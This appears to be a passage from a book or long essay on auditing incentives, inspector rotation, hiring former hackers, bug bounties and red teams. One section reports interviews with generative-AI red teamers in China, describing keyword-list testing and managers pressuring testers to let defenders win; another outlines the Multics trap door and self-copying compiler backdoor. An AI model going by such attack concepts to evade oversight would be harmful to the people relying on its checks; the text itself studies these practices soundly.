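The readings in the old reports clustered just on the safe side of a legal limit. Poor eyesight or bad instruments can't easily explain this, because such errors would have scattered the readings in both directions. The auditors even failed to report that some plants were very clean, which nobody had any reason to conceal. Duflo and colleagues suggest that it was cheaper to write down a number just under the limit than to take a measurement, in which case *d* in the formula was sometimes zero because nobody had looked. They estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the trial, cost about 40,000 rupees, well above what plants typically paid.

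Some auditing firms worked under both systems at once (nine in the first year and 15 in the second). Their readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at plants in the new system than in the old one. This largely rules out the possibility that the new system merely attracted better firms. A firm could have sent its best team to the plants where the engineers might check, but that would also have been a response to incentives.

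It is harder to tell which incentive changed the auditors' reporting. Plants in the new system could no longer choose, dismiss or pay their auditors, which made the auditors largely independent of them. But the auditors also earned more, had their work checked and eventually became eligible for a bonus for accuracy. Duflo and colleagues introduced all of these changes except the bonus together because they thought each would be weak alone. For instance, a flat fee does little good if the plant can still pick a lenient auditor, and an auditor whom nobody checks can take a bribe. When the bonus began, reported pollution levels jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect. But that comparison relies on timing, because all the auditors in the new system became eligible at once.

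About six months after the last audit, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system than at those in the comparison group. The improvement was in water pollution, with little change in air pollution. It came mainly from the dirtiest plants, and the proportion of readings within the limits hardly changed. This fits the behavior of the regulator, which threatened to close or cut off a plant in fewer than 10 percent of cases when a reading was less than one and a half times the limit, but in more than 70 percent when it was over ten times the limit. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the average improvement, and trimming the highest readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

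Payment had a much larger effect in Gujarat than the 8 percent found in the factory audits. The two studies measured different things, so the sizes aren't strictly comparable, but the auditors also had different customers. In the factory audits, the brand nearly always decided which factories to audit and who would pay. An auditing company that serves large brands has to keep their trust, even when a factory pays for a particular visit. In Gujarat, the plant both chose and paid its auditor, and an auditor known for leniency could expect more work. The power to choose and dismiss an examiner may therefore matter more than who pays the fee.

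### What a new auditor has to learn

Gujarat already barred auditing firms from working for the same plant for more than three years in a row, but false reports were still common. Under that system, a new auditor wanted the plant's approval as much as the old one did. Replacing an examiner can solve problems caused by boredom or friendship, but it doesn't remove the incentive to please the customer.

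Rotation also has a drawback, debated mainly in financial auditing, which is that each new auditor has to learn the client's books. Three former chairmen of the US Securities and Exchange Commission argued for compulsory rotation at the time of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the 2002 law that tightened the supervision of company auditors, but Congress didn't adopt it. Duflo and colleagues, who favour taking the choice of auditor away from the client, accept that an auditor may need to stay for more than a year because this learning takes time. A newcomer may not know that a company's sales always jump in December, and may waste a week investigating a harmless jump or fail to notice that this year's is twice the usual size.

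They did not measure how long newcomers take to learn a place, but some arithmetic shows when it would matter. Suppose a newcomer finds 15 percent more problems per hour of examination than someone who has been before. That advantage disappears if learning the place takes up more than 13 percent of the newcomer's time, since 1 − 1/1.15 is 0.13. That is about an hour of an eight-hour factory visit, or just under four days of a 30-day audit of a company's accounts. A large company's accounts could easily take longer than that to understand. A restaurant kitchen takes only a few minutes to learn, so the inspectors in Florida worked in conditions that suited newcomers unusually well, and their results are a poor guide to auditing a bank.

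The effect of changing auditors also depends heavily on whether an organization replaces the person or the firm. Short and colleagues recommend rotating individual auditors, whereas most proposals in financial auditing are for rotating whole firms. California requires companies to change the firm that verifies their greenhouse gas reports every six years. A new auditor from the same firm can read a predecessor's notes, which saves time but may lead them to look in the same places. A new firm doesn't have those notes, but it has less reason to defend last year's conclusions.

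The FDA's records suggest a compromise in which two inspectors take turns, so that both keep their knowledge of the plant but neither inspects it twice in a row. Ball thinks complete rotation would prevent more recalls, but taking turns may be better for a system that takes weeks to learn.

### Perception, skill and incentives

The advantage of new inspectors in Florida is the result most likely to reflect perception, since a reminder alone produced a similar gain. The effects of training and experience reflect skill, because both help an auditor recognize violations at any factory. Incentives explain most of what went wrong in Gujarat, including the measurements that nobody took. The 4 percent reduction when a factory auditor returns could reflect perception, incentives or a shorter visit. The medical-device results could be due to the plants' behaviour as much as the inspectors'.

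A hospital could plant faults to learn whether its examiner misses problems or is unwilling to report them. Duflo and colleagues mention a similar theoretical scheme, in which an employer secretly changes something at random and sees whether the monitor reports it. Suppose the hospital plants ten faults, such as an unlocked records cabinet and a password taped to a screen. In half the departments, chosen at random, the examiner reports to the department head, and in the other half to a board member who has no stake in the result. If the examiner reports six of the ten faults to department heads and eight to the board member, the examiner was probably unwilling to report two of them to department heads. The examiner most likely missed the remaining two, which a different examiner or a better checklist might catch. But the hospital can plant only faults it has already thought of, so the test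 can't measure how well an examiner would spot a threat like the photocopiers.

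## How security agencies recruited hackers

Security agencies and software companies have recruited people experienced at breaking into computers, hoping they would think of attacks that the staff had not. Whether this works depends on who gets hired, since the hiring process tends to exclude people with unconventional backgrounds, and on how long the recruits keep thinking differently from their colleagues.

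### Tiger teams and Multics

By the early 1970s, groups of experts known as tiger teams had shown they could break into several major operating systems, including one from IBM. The managers of those systems rarely let anyone publish the details. Karger and Schell (1974) complained about this in *Multics Security Evaluation*, which is itself an exception.

Multics let many people share one large computer, and its designers had made security a goal from the start. The Air Force wanted to run it in the Pentagon for users with different security clearances, and proposed a research project to make it safer. Honeywell, which sold the system, declined because it considered Multics secure enough already. According to Karger and Schell's *Thirty Years Later* (2002), the Air Force then had its own people attack the system to show that the work was needed.

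The attackers found ways around the access checks in both the hardware and the software. They forged a user's identity, obtained the password file and altered the records that would have shown what they had done. They also hid a "trap door", a secret way in that opens only for someone who knows the key, in the copy of Multics that developers used at MIT, and Honeywell unknowingly delivered it to the Pentagon as part of the product. Karger and Schell thought this result was much more important than the others. The trap door was harmless as written. Although the 1974 report hinted that it existed, nobody found it until about a year after publication, when it produced an odd error during a security audit at General Motors.

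The report also described how a trap door could hide in a compiler, the program that turns source code into a form the computer can run. The compiler would add a trap door whenever it compiled the operating system, and would copy the code that did this into each new version of itself. Customers who rebuilt everything from clean source code would still get the trap door. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, later built a working version and described it in a 1984 lecture, crediting the idea to an "unknown Air Force document".

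This was a new kind of threat, at least to Honeywell, whose checks had missed the trap door. The discovery may have had nothing to do with unfamiliarity with the system. Karger and Schell were outsiders in that they worked for the customer, which wanted evidence of flaws. But both had belonged to the MIT team that developed Multics, and had left only months before anyone considered an evaluation. They also had no special access. The Air Force bought time on MIT's computer, as other customers could, and any user there could read the source code.

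The Multics case therefore supports using examiners who know a system well and don't answer to the company that sells it. Honeywell's own engineers might have found the same flaws if given the same assignment, but a company that considers its product secure has little reason to assign anyone to look for them.

Karger and Schell were also frank about the limits of their method. A tiger team can show that flaws exist, but can't show that none remain. In 2002 they called authorized hacking "utterly useless" for finding a trap door that waits for a secret key, because a tester who doesn't know the key will almost never trigger it. (Karger was working for an ethical hacking group at IBM at the time.)

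### What underground hackers knew

The recruits of the 1990s had much less conventional backgrounds. In *Wearing Many Hats* (2022), Goerzen and Coleman used dozens of interviews and old records to trace how underground hackers became employable. Adam Shostack, who was there for much of what they describe, vouches for most of their account in a blog post of the same name.

Hackers had been trading methods of attack on electronic bulletin boards since the 1980s. In 1993 Scott Chasin started Bugtraq, a public mailing list where anyone could describe a security flaw in full. Official advisories from the Computer Emergency Response Team at Carnegie Mellon University often left out the details, which system administrators could use to check for a flaw but attackers could also use. Goerzen and Coleman, in *From subversives to CEOs*, describe Bugtraq as a meeting place for hackers, academics, system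 administrators and software companies, with early messages coming from NASA addresses and from individuals with no institutional affiliation.

The hackers often disagreed with software companies about what counted as a threat. In March 1997 a free-software developer named Jeremy Allison released a program that extracted scrambled passwords from Microsoft's Windows NT. It worked only for someone with administrator access, and Microsoft replied that this was not a flaw, just a reminder to protect administrators' accounts. Microsoft knew how its own software worked, but its critics had thought more about what an intruder would do next. An intruder who already had administrator access could still gain by trying the passwords on other systems, if people had reused them.

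Companies often dismissed security flaws as "theoretical", so hackers released tools that demonstrated them. The L0pht, a Boston group, produced a password cracker for Windows, and the Cult of the Dead Cow released a program for controlling Windows machines remotely. In 1997, Microsoft held a dinner for three of its critics, and one of them, the L0pht's Peiter Zatko, known as Mudge, nearly walked out. By 2002, when Bill Gates declared security the company's highest priority, Microsoft was hiring from the same hacker community. One recruit, Window Snyder, started a conference where hackers spoke to Microsoft's engineers.

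Goerzen and Coleman make a good case that hackers exposed many flaws and forced companies to fix them. It is harder to show that hackers discovered new kinds of threat. Karger and Schell saw "few, if any, fundamentally new vulnerabilities" in the products of 2002 compared with those they had studied in the 1970s. They had a motive to stress the importance of their early work, but their report had predicted several sorts of malicious software that later became common, so their examples are hard to dismiss. Much of the knowledge that hackers had and companies lacked was about which old mistakes were present in products that millions of people used.

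### The L0pht at the Senate

On May 19, 1998, seven members of the hacker group L0pht told a Senate committee that the internet was dangerously fragile and that they could take it down in 30 minutes. They testified under their hacker names, such as "Space Rogue".

In Decipher's oral history *Thirty Minutes or Less* (2025), members of Mudge's hacker group recall that newspapers had written about them before they testified to the Senate, and that a Senate aide came to meet them in their workshop. Mudge had been giving free classes at the Defense Department, the CIA and the National Security Agency (NSA), but had turned down several invitations to testify because the group distrusted the government. He agreed after officials explained that they wanted to raise public awareness and offered to go over the questions beforehand. The government wanted persuasive witnesses and chose people whose message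 it already knew something about.

The other witness was Peter Neumann, an established computer security specialist, so his testimony can be roughly compared with the hackers'. According to the National Security Archive's *Cybersecurity* (2019), both Neumann and the hackers criticized companies for failing to build security into their products, and both described weaknesses in power, transport, banking and telecommunications. The L0pht also brought a discovery of its own, a flaw Mudge had found in the system that directs traffic between the networks that make up the internet. But the group had already told the manufacturers, who had fixed it, so the hearing informed the press of a flaw the engineers already knew about. The committee's chairman made one of the points that has held up best when he asked whether foreign governments might hire groups like the L0pht.

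The hearing is evidence that outsiders can attract attention to a threat. Seven hackers with stage names got onto national television, while Neumann's written testimony was unlikely to attract such coverage. The hearing does not show that the hackers saw threats that an established specialist had missed.

### Who passed the background check

In January 2000 the L0pht merged with @stake, a new security consultancy that advertised its hacker staff. Some federal officials were uneasy. Dave Jarrell, who worked for the government's computer incident response centre, told Route Fifty's *Cyber Eye* (2000) that trust would have to develop over time as they worked together.

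That summer @stake tried to hire Mark Abene, who as "Phiber Optik" had been one of the best-known hackers in America. Poulsen (2000) reported in *@Stake jilts Phiber Optik* that the company withdrew the offer late in the process and that, according to Abene, the recruiter said only that it had run a background check. Abene had spent ten months in prison after a hacking conviction in 1993. Poulsen disclosed that he had a hacking conviction too. None of the L0pht's members was known to have committed a computer crime. Space Rogue, who had recently left @stake, said companies had gone from saying "we don't hire hackers" to "we don't hire criminals".

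Other security companies used similar rules. Foundstone asked applicants whether they had ever knowingly entered a system without permission and rejected those who said yes, according to *Should You Trust a Reformed Hacker?* (Salkever, 2000). That question excludes only people who answer it honestly. A rule against hiring people with convictions similarly misses those who were never caught. Chris Goggans, a former member of the hacker group Legion of Doom, said he had been lucky never to face prosecution. By 2000 he was a director of a security firm and would have rejected an applicant with a felony conviction, because hiring one could affect the firm's insurance and the applicant might not get a defence clearance.

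The companies had reason to be careful. One organization hired a well-known hacker to test its security, and later found an underground magazine featuring his exploits inside its network on the cover. Some companies made exceptions. Abene worked as a consultant for the accounting firm Ernst & Young after leaving prison, according to Fortune (2015). Phoenix New Times' *Hacker, Cracker, Watchman, Spy* recounts how an Arizona internet provider made a man its head of security after he stole its master password and called to offer his services.

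The preference for conventional credentials may matter more than the ban on criminals to an organization that wants to find unfamiliar threats. Salkever found that @stake, Foundstone and PricewaterhouseCoopers all prized applicants who had security clearances or had worked for very large companies. Clients found such people reassuring. But someone who has spent years at one large company probably shares many assumptions with the staff of another, so their findings may overlap with the staff's from the first day.

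### How the agencies recruited

Government agencies had the same problem under stricter rules. In 2011 GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, put a coded puzzle on an anonymous website and directed people who solved it to a job advertisement. Applicants had to be British citizens, and GCHQ excluded anyone who had hacked illegally. In July 2012 Keith Alexander, the director of the NSA, asked for help in protecting networks at the hacker conference DEF CON. On its recruitment page for the event, the NSA told hackers that a few past indiscretions would not automatically disqualify them.

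A public puzzle lets self-taught people prove themselves without a degree. However, everyone who passes has succeeded at the same task and may have done so in the same way, a drawback that Hong and Page's model would predict. An agency that wanted variety could set several quite different puzzles and hire some of the people who solved only one.

Drug rules kept out other candidates. In 2014 FBI director James Comey complained that some of the young people he wanted to hire to fight computer crime smoked cannabis. At the time, the bureau barred anyone who had used it in the previous three years. It shortened the period to one year in 2021. In November 2015 the Justice Department's inspector general reported that background checks had deterred some computer security specialists from applying to the FBI and other government employers, according to Defense One's *Pentagon Launches First-of-Its-Kind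 Bug Bounty Program* (2016).

Agencies still adjust the rules when they can't fill posts. In 2025 Britain's armed forces opened a fast route for cyber specialists, with about one month of basic training instead of ten weeks and starting pay above £40,000. This should help recruit people who are put off by the longer training or could earn more elsewhere, but it does nothing for those who would fail the security check.

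Each of these filters has a purpose, and dropping them would be reckless for some jobs. But together they may remove many of the people whose experience differs most from the staff's. For instance, a nationality rule excludes everyone who learned to attack computers in another country, although the US missile defence agency once deliberately chose an all-British team.

The public record of these campaigns shows what agencies asked for and whom they excluded, but not what threats the recruits later found. Secrecy would hide successes as well as failures, so the lack of published discoveries shouldn't count against the recruits or in favour of the policy.

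### Hack the Pentagon

In 2016 the Defense Department tried a way to use hackers without employing them. It offered to pay for valid security flaws in five public websites, in what it called the US government's first bug bounty. The main results come from the Department of Defense's *"Hack the Pentagon" Fact Sheet* (2016), and the number of people who sent reports from the Belfer Center's *Pentagon's First Bug Bounty Exceeded All Expectations*, an account by Ash Carter, then the Secretary of Defense:

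| Hack the Pentagon, April 18 to May 12, 2016 | |
|---|---|
| People registered | 1,410 |
| People who sent at least one report | More than 250 |
| Reports | 1,189 |
| Valid flaws, not counting duplicates | 138 |
| Cost | $150,000, about half of it paid to hackers |
| Cost per valid flaw | About $1,090 |

The U.S. Digital Service's *Identifying Security Vulnerabilities in Department of Defense Websites* reports that the department's earlier penetration tests had missed these flaws. In an interview for *Drive It Like You Stole It* (Fisher, 2021), Alex Romero, who was responsible for the sites' security, said, "We thought we were pretty good, but it turns out we weren't." He said the department had run "all sorts of pen tests and red teams" because it didn't want the hackers to embarrass it. The organizers had also asked the military's own offensive hacking units to attack first.

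This is better evidence than the browser records in one respect, because other testers had already searched the same websites and missed the 138 flaws that the outsiders found. But there were more than a thousand outsiders, and nobody recorded how many hours either group spent. That many additional people would have found something even if they had all thought like the insiders. The first report came in 13 minutes after the start. If it was valid, it suggests that finding at least one of the flaws took more attention rather than a new way of thinking.

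The two official accounts also don't break down the flaws by kind, so all 138 could have been further instances of mistakes that the department's testers knew well. Neither account separates duplicates from false alarms among the other 1,051 reports. A count of the duplicates would have helped the department estimate how many flaws remained.

The department said that a comparable review by an outside firm would have cost more than $1 million. Both figures are for work by outsiders, so they can't show whether outsiders are better value than staff. The $150,000 contract price also leaves out the time of the department's own people, who held daily calls and kept a team on standby to make repairs.

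Even this programme required participants to be "U.S. persons" who were not on a Treasury sanctions list, according to SecurityWeek. Gizmodo's *Why Hackers With Sketchy Pasts Should Avoid Hack the Pentagon* said that people with criminal records could take part but probably wouldn't get paid, because the department checked the background of anyone who earned a reward. This policy was looser than a hiring rule, because the department could still learn of a flaw from someone it would never employ. But a person who expects no payment has little reason to spend a week looking for flaws.

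The greater restriction was on what they could attack. The department kept critical systems out of the programme, so hackers could find threats only where it let them look. But in 2021, according to The Record's *Hack the Air Force 2.0*, it extended a separate programme, which accepts reports without paying for them, from public websites to every publicly accessible system, including industrial controls. An official said this increased the number of units covered from 2,400 to about 24 million. There have been more than 40 bug bounties since 2016, according to a more recent Department of Defense summary. Classified systems are still off limits to these hackers, so people who can't or won't get a clearance never see the systems where a missed threat might do the most harm.

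The programme also needed allies inside the department. When Romero first proposed a bounty, the department's lawyers told him it was a horrible idea, and some of his superiors later said that it didn't need to succeed. He had been a hacker before joining the military. Lisa Wiswell, who managed the programme, had spent about ten years around hackers, partly through her work at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Neither was an outsider in terms of employment. Persuading an organization to listen to people it would not hire may be one of the more useful things a recruit with an unusual background can do.

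### How an outsider becomes an insider

In *Hacking Security*, Goerzen and Coleman argue that many hackers "lost their oppositional edge" when they took jobs in industry in the 2000s. This could happen because managers decide what employees examine, or because recruits stop checking part of a system after colleagues have explained a few times why it is safe. Recruits might also hold back criticism that could lead a client not to renew a contract.

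In September 2003, @stake's chief technology officer, Dan Geer, helped write a report arguing that Microsoft's dominance threatened everyone's security. @stake, which counted Microsoft as a major client, dismissed Geer, and his departure became public the day after the report came out, according to Computerworld's *Anti-Microsoft security report mired in politics*. An @stake official said the reason was "ethics and respect for clients", not the report's content. Chris Wysopal, who had testified to the Senate as the L0pht's "Weld Pond" and was now @stake's director of research, said the firm accepted the report's basic premise but found it one-sided.

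Some people took this as the end of the L0pht's independence. But Geer had never been a member, as Shostack pointed out at the time, so the case can't show how employment affected Geer's views as a hacker. Wysopal may also have sincerely thought the report was one-sided. Still, the case does show what an @stake employee could expect after publicly criticizing a large client, and any former hacker on the staff could see that too. According to *L0pht in Transition*, the L0pht's members left or lost their jobs in the few years after the January 2000 merger, and the security company Symantec bought @stake in 2004.

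A recruit's growing resemblance to the staff can look like improvement. In the earlier example of a system with 100 flaws, the outsider finds 24 flaws alone and an insider finds 32. Suppose that after a few years the outsider has moved halfway towards the insider's habits, and now finds each type A flaw with probability 0.35 and each type B flaw with probability 0.175. After a few more years the two are identical:

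| Recruit | Flaws found alone | Flaws added to a team of three insiders |
|---|---|---|
| On arrival | 24 | 11.8 |
| Halfway to the insider's habits | 28 | 8.6 |
| Same as an insider | 32 | 5.5 |

A manager who looked only at individual results would see the recruit finding a third more flaws and might promote them, even though their value to the team had fallen by more than half. But people don't necessarily lose one skill as they learn another. If the recruit became as good as an insider at finding type A flaws and stayed just as good at type B, they would add 14 flaws to the team's findings, more than on the first day. None of these histories records whether recruits kept their old skills or lost them. An employer could find out by recording who reported each flaw and checking each year whether a former hacker's findings overlapped more with those of colleagues.

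People in the same profession can also come to share an outlook. In 2019 Alex Stamos, a former @stake employee who had been Facebook's chief security officer, told a conference of security researchers that the field was neglecting most of the harm that technology does to people. Security staff look for technical flaws that let someone in, but much more harm comes from what Stamos called abuse, in which people use a product's normal features to do harm, for example to harass a former partner. Goerzen and Coleman add that a company's business model can be the underlying weakness, and that companies seldom pay security researchers to examine it.

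In 2016, the news organization ProPublica showed that advertisers could use Facebook's tools to hide housing advertisements from certain demographic groups, without breaking into anything. Former hackers had been working in company security teams for more than a decade by then, but journalists made the problem public. Facebook's staff may have already known about it, so this doesn't prove that they couldn't see it. But it suggests that an organization that hired hackers in 2002 for a different point of view might need to hire someone else now.

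The usual reply is that professional hackers never entirely join the organization. They attend conferences such as DEF CON and Black Hat, enter hacking competitions, and hunt for bounties on other companies' products in their spare time. Help Net Security's *What motivates hackers and what makes them walk away*, on a survey by the bounty company Bugcrowd, reports that some bug hunters hold security jobs while others work in unrelated fields. An employee who spends the weekend attacking an unfamiliar product has no colleague to explain why it is safe. That should help preserve the wide experience of flaws that distinguished hackers from testers in the interviews by Votipka and colleagues.

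Outside ties are probably better at keeping a hacker's techniques current than at protecting the hacker's independence. An employee can learn a new attack at a conference but still needs the employer's permission to try it at work, and may still hesitate to criticize a client. Most people at the conference are also security specialists, who would be as likely as anyone in the field to overlook the sort of abuse Stamos described. The ties also depend on goodwill. In 2013, a year after Alexander's appeal and weeks after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of the NSA's surveillance, DEF CON's founder asked federal employees to stay away.

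## How organizations treat outsiders' warnings, true and false

An outsider helps only if the organization lets them look in the right place, hears what they found and believes it. In the earlier example of a system with 100 flaws, an outsider found 11.8 flaws that three insiders had missed, while a fourth insider found 5.5. Those figures assume that the organization acts on every finding. If it acted on all of the fourth insider's new findings but only 47 percent of the outsider's, the two would be equally useful. An organization that discounts warnings from unfamiliar people can therefore lose the whole benefit of hiring an outsider instead of another insider.

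### What testers may look for

For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who test generative AI or work closely with testers. The interviewees included company employees, two testers from outsourcing firms, university researchers, and an outside expert on risk management. More than half had less than a year of red teaming experience.

One interviewee worked for a social media company whose AI system wrote comments beneath users' posts. Each of the team's four members watched for a different set of keywords, and they discussed only those words. A risk expert helping to test a government chatbot received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would repeat any of them. A chatbot that gave dangerous medical advice in inoffensive language would pass both tests. The expert had a different employer and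 background from the organization's staff, but almost anyone given the same list would have looked for the same problems.

The lists reflected what regulators would punish. An engineer at an e-commerce company told the researchers that regulators were unlikely to single the company out, so the company put shareholders first and aimed to be "the second least" compliant in its industry. A company with that aim has little reason to address a new kind of threat, because no regulator is checking for it yet.

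Late testing also limits what a team can usefully report. Eleven interviewees said red teaming starts after developers have built the software, and four said it sometimes starts just before release. At that point a developer can still block a bad answer easily, but fixing a fault in the basic design may take months of extra work.

Sometimes testers narrow the search themselves. One researcher said that testers who know how their colleagues trained a model tend to look for bugs that come from the training, which the defenders are ready for. The risk expert's manager steered testers away from attacks already described online, on the grounds that the engineers "would have fixed it already", but nobody seems to have checked whether they had.

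### Testers whom managers wanted to lose

Both outsourced testers described pressure to let the defenders, or "blue team", win. One tester's group was testing an AI weather system when it got into the underlying system and paused the sensors that supplied the data. The defenders had no way to close the hole. Senior people had liked the group's first fake disaster reports, which they thought would make good publicity, but the tester recalled that they later became furious and ordered the group to stop. On the fifth day of an exercise, the other tester's boss hinted that a win for the defenders would avoid trouble later. In one government project, six junior testers faced 17 senior engineers.

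Working for a different employer did not protect these testers. An outsourcing firm wants its client's next contract, much as the auditors in Gujarat wanted the approval of the plants that chose them.

The managers might describe these events differently. Pausing live weather sensors could endanger people, so an order to stop may have been sensible. Ren and colleagues also found many of their interviewees through other interviewees, and a sample of 17 is too small to show how common such pressure is. But stopping a dangerous attack doesn't require leaving the vulnerability unfixed, and the tester's account suggests that the managers cared about the test's result as well as the risk.

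Zenko describes a milder form of the same resistance among American officials and executives. Most leaders say they value dissent, but few encourage it, because they believe somebody will warn them about any serious problem in time. They are also more comfortable studying an opponent than studying themselves. Military commands train many intelligence analysts to think like the enemy, but only a handful of people look for flaws in the command's own campaign plan.

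### Why groups overlook what only one person knows

Even a manager who wants to hear warnings may miss one in a meeting. Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, asked groups of four students to choose one of three imaginary candidates for student body president. One candidate was clearly the best on the full evidence. When every member had read all of it, 83 percent of the groups chose that candidate. In other groups, each member received all of the best candidate's bad points but only a few of the good ones, though the four together had them all. Only 18 percent of those groups chose the best candidate.

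Psychologists call this arrangement a hidden profile, because the best choice stays hidden until people combine what they know. Part of the explanation is simple arithmetic. Suppose each person mentions any given fact they know with probability 0.3. A fact that all four people know will come up with probability

$$1 - (1 - 0.3)^4 = 0.76$$

while a fact that only one of them knows will come up with probability 0.3. This is the coverage formula again. It favours an outsider during the search, when finding what nobody else finds is valuable, but it works against the outsider in the meeting, where nobody else can raise the point.

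Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012) combined 65 studies of more than 3,000 groups in *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making*. Groups spent much more time on facts everyone knew than on facts only some members knew. When the facts needed to find the best answer were split among members, known as a hidden profile, groups were eight times less likely to find it than groups whose members all had the full information. Groups that brought out more of the unshared facts tended to choose better.

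A hospital's outside tester is better placed than these students were. The tester has a written report and probably a place on the agenda, and the staff expect to hear something new. That expectation seems to help. In *Expert Roles and Information Exchange during Discussion* (1995), Stasser, Stewart and Wittenbaum gave groups a murder mystery, and the groups discussed more of the unshared clues when everyone knew which member had extra information about which suspect. But if the tester has left before the managers meet to set the budget, someone else has to bring up the photocopiers.

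### Real dissenters and assigned ones

An organization that worries about too much agreement can appoint a devil's advocate, as Israeli intelligence did after 1973. *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared sincere dissenters with people assigned to argue against the group. The sincere dissenters prompted more and better ideas than devil's advocates did in any of three versions of the role. A companion study, *Improving Decision Making by Means of Dissent* (Nemeth and colleagues, 2001), found that people who heard a devil's advocate tended to think of more arguments for the view they already held.

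One plausible reason is that a sincere dissenter will still disagree after the meeting ends, so the others have to work out why an apparently sensible person holds that view. They can treat an assigned advocate's argument as a formality, and may leave feeling they have considered the other side. The experiments were short and the participants had little at stake, so a devil's advocate with a permanent post and access to secret files might do better.

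A sincere dissenter can help even when wrong. In *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006) gave 135 groups of three a hiring decision in which members had to pool their information to identify the best candidate. Groups whose members all initially preferred the same wrong candidate hardly ever found the right one. Groups that began in disagreement found the right candidate more often, even when no member had initially preferred that candidate, mainly because they discussed the evidence more intensively. Groups did better still when one member had favoured the right candidate from the start.

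These results give an organization a reason to hire someone who sees things differently instead of assigning an employee to pretend to. But the benefit depends on discussion, and many red teams hand their findings to a headquarters and never meet the people who decide what to do about them.

### The aviation red team before September 2001

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a red team after a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 in 1988. The team had four to eight members at a time, who travelled to airports in the United States and abroad and tried to get fake bombs and weapons past security, which was then the responsibility of the airlines and their contractors. The testers were outsiders to the airlines, but they worked for the agency that had to act on what they found.

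The FAA's red team could support its warnings with its record of getting through airport security, rather than by argument alone. In *Statement of Bogdan Dzakovic*, Dzakovic (2003), who had been one of the team's leaders since 1995, told the national commission investigating the attacks of September 11, 2001, that the team had breached security up to 90 percent of the time. He said that where the FAA's field offices reported that an airport's screeners caught 90 percent of test objects, the red team would find that they caught about 10 percent.

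The FAA's field offices and its red team ran very different tests. The field offices had to put the fake bomb in an uncluttered bag, turned so that it would show up clearly on the X-ray. The red team hid its fake bombs among other things, as a terrorist would. The FAA considered a test fair enough to support a fine only if it met the field offices' criteria, which airlines knew in advance. The FAA told the U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General (2002) that the red team's findings were unsuitable for enforcement because its methods went beyond those criteria. The FAA had created the team to test security in ways that its ordinary inspectors did not, but those differences kept it from using the results in its ordinary procedures.

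After the attacks, Dzakovic filed a formal complaint accusing the FAA's managers of suppressing the team's findings. The Inspector General investigated and disagreed with him on several points:

| Dzakovic's account | What the Inspector General found |
|---|---|
| In Frankfurt in 1996 all 31 fake bombs got through, and the FAA did nothing | Officials trained screeners with X-ray pictures of the bags and pressed Germany to add more layers of security |
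| At San Juan, Puerto Rico, a manager stopped the tests and ordered him not to write a report | The team filed a report, and went back to the airport in 1999, 2000 and 2001 |
| From August 1999 testers had to give notice of some visits, and two airports then scored 100 percent | The failure rate was slightly higher after the rule began |
| The FAA dropped kinds of test that gave bad results | The team kept running all of its main kinds of test |

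The figures on advance notice are less conclusive than they appear, because the later results probably include many surprise tests. Dzakovic said he obeyed the rule on two trips and then went back to arriving unannounced. The manager who made the rule said he did so to save money, because testers often arrived to find the explosives detectors out of service. Dzakovic also maintained that the team returned to San Juan for different tests, so those visits could not show whether anyone had fixed the original problem.

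The Inspector General found no evidence of a cover-up, but found that the FAA had no reliable way to act on a warning. Headquarters sent summaries of the team's reports to the field offices, and sent some airlines letters telling them to correct problems. The field offices were responsible for following up, but headquarters usually didn't show them the letters or the airlines' replies. Nobody at headquarters kept track of whether the airlines had fixed anything. Headquarters also didn't tell the testers what had happened, which may explain why Dzakovic thought nothing had been done about Frankfurt.

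The U.S. Office of Special Counsel (2003), which handles complaints from federal whistleblowers, told the President that the investigation had confirmed the core of Dzakovic's complaint. It concluded that the FAA had grossly mismanaged the programme and so created "a substantial and specific danger to public safety", which was stronger language than the Inspector General's "programmatic weaknesses". The Office also complained that the government had not named anyone responsible. According to its press release, Admiral James Loy, who ran the agency that took over airport security, promised to stop "sending reports to headquarters that were never acted upon".

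Dzakovic rejected the investigation, saying the Inspector General's office had ignored his witnesses and had refused to act when he went there before the attacks. Whichever account is closer to the truth, airlines kept failing the tests for about a decade. When the Inspector General's own staff ran covert tests after September 2001, they also found an "alarmingly high" failure rate.

The attacks might have succeeded even if the FAA had listened to the red team. According to the commission's 2004 final report, the hijackers probably relied on small knives, and the airlines' guidelines allowed blades shorter than four inches, so screeners who enforced the rules perfectly would still have let those knives through. The team had found many cases of a known threat, bombs and weapons getting past screeners, but stopping the hijackers would also have required a different idea of what a hijacker might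 want.

### Team B

In 1976 a group of outsiders had all the access and attention that the FAA's testers lacked, but much of what it concluded that could later be checked was wrong. Critics had accused the CIA of underestimating the growth of Soviet nuclear forces, and a board that advised the President on intelligence asked for a competing analysis. George H. W. Bush, then the director of central intelligence, let three panels of outsiders reread the CIA's evidence. Two dealt with fairly narrow questions about air defence and missile accuracy. The third, usually called Team B, studied Soviet strategic objectives and was chaired by Richard Pipes, a historian of Russia at Harvard.

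The panel's report, *Intelligence Community Experiment in Competitive Analysis* (1976), openly states that the organizers picked people known to take a gloomier view of the Soviet threat than the intelligence agencies did. Not all of them were new to government. Daniel Graham had directed the Defense Intelligence Agency, and Paul Nitze, one of the panel's advisers, had been deputy secretary of defense. Team B's organizers chose members for the views they already held, whereas Hong and Page argued for choosing people who search for answers in different ways.

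Team B argued that the CIA relied too much on what satellites could count, and that it assumed Soviet leaders thought about nuclear war as Americans did. The panel believed the Soviet Union was seeking military superiority and preparing to fight and win a nuclear war, not just to deter one.

Anne Hessing Cahn (1993), in *Team B*, compared some of the panel's claims with later information. The panel expected the Soviet Union to have 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but it had 235. The panel also looked for and found no signs that the Soviet navy could detect submarines by means other than sound, yet suggested that the navy might already have deployed such a system without anyone noticing. Raymond Garthoff, who had worked on official estimates of Soviet forces, later wrote that nearly all of Team B's criticisms of the CIA had proved wrong, and that its corrections always made the threat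 look larger.

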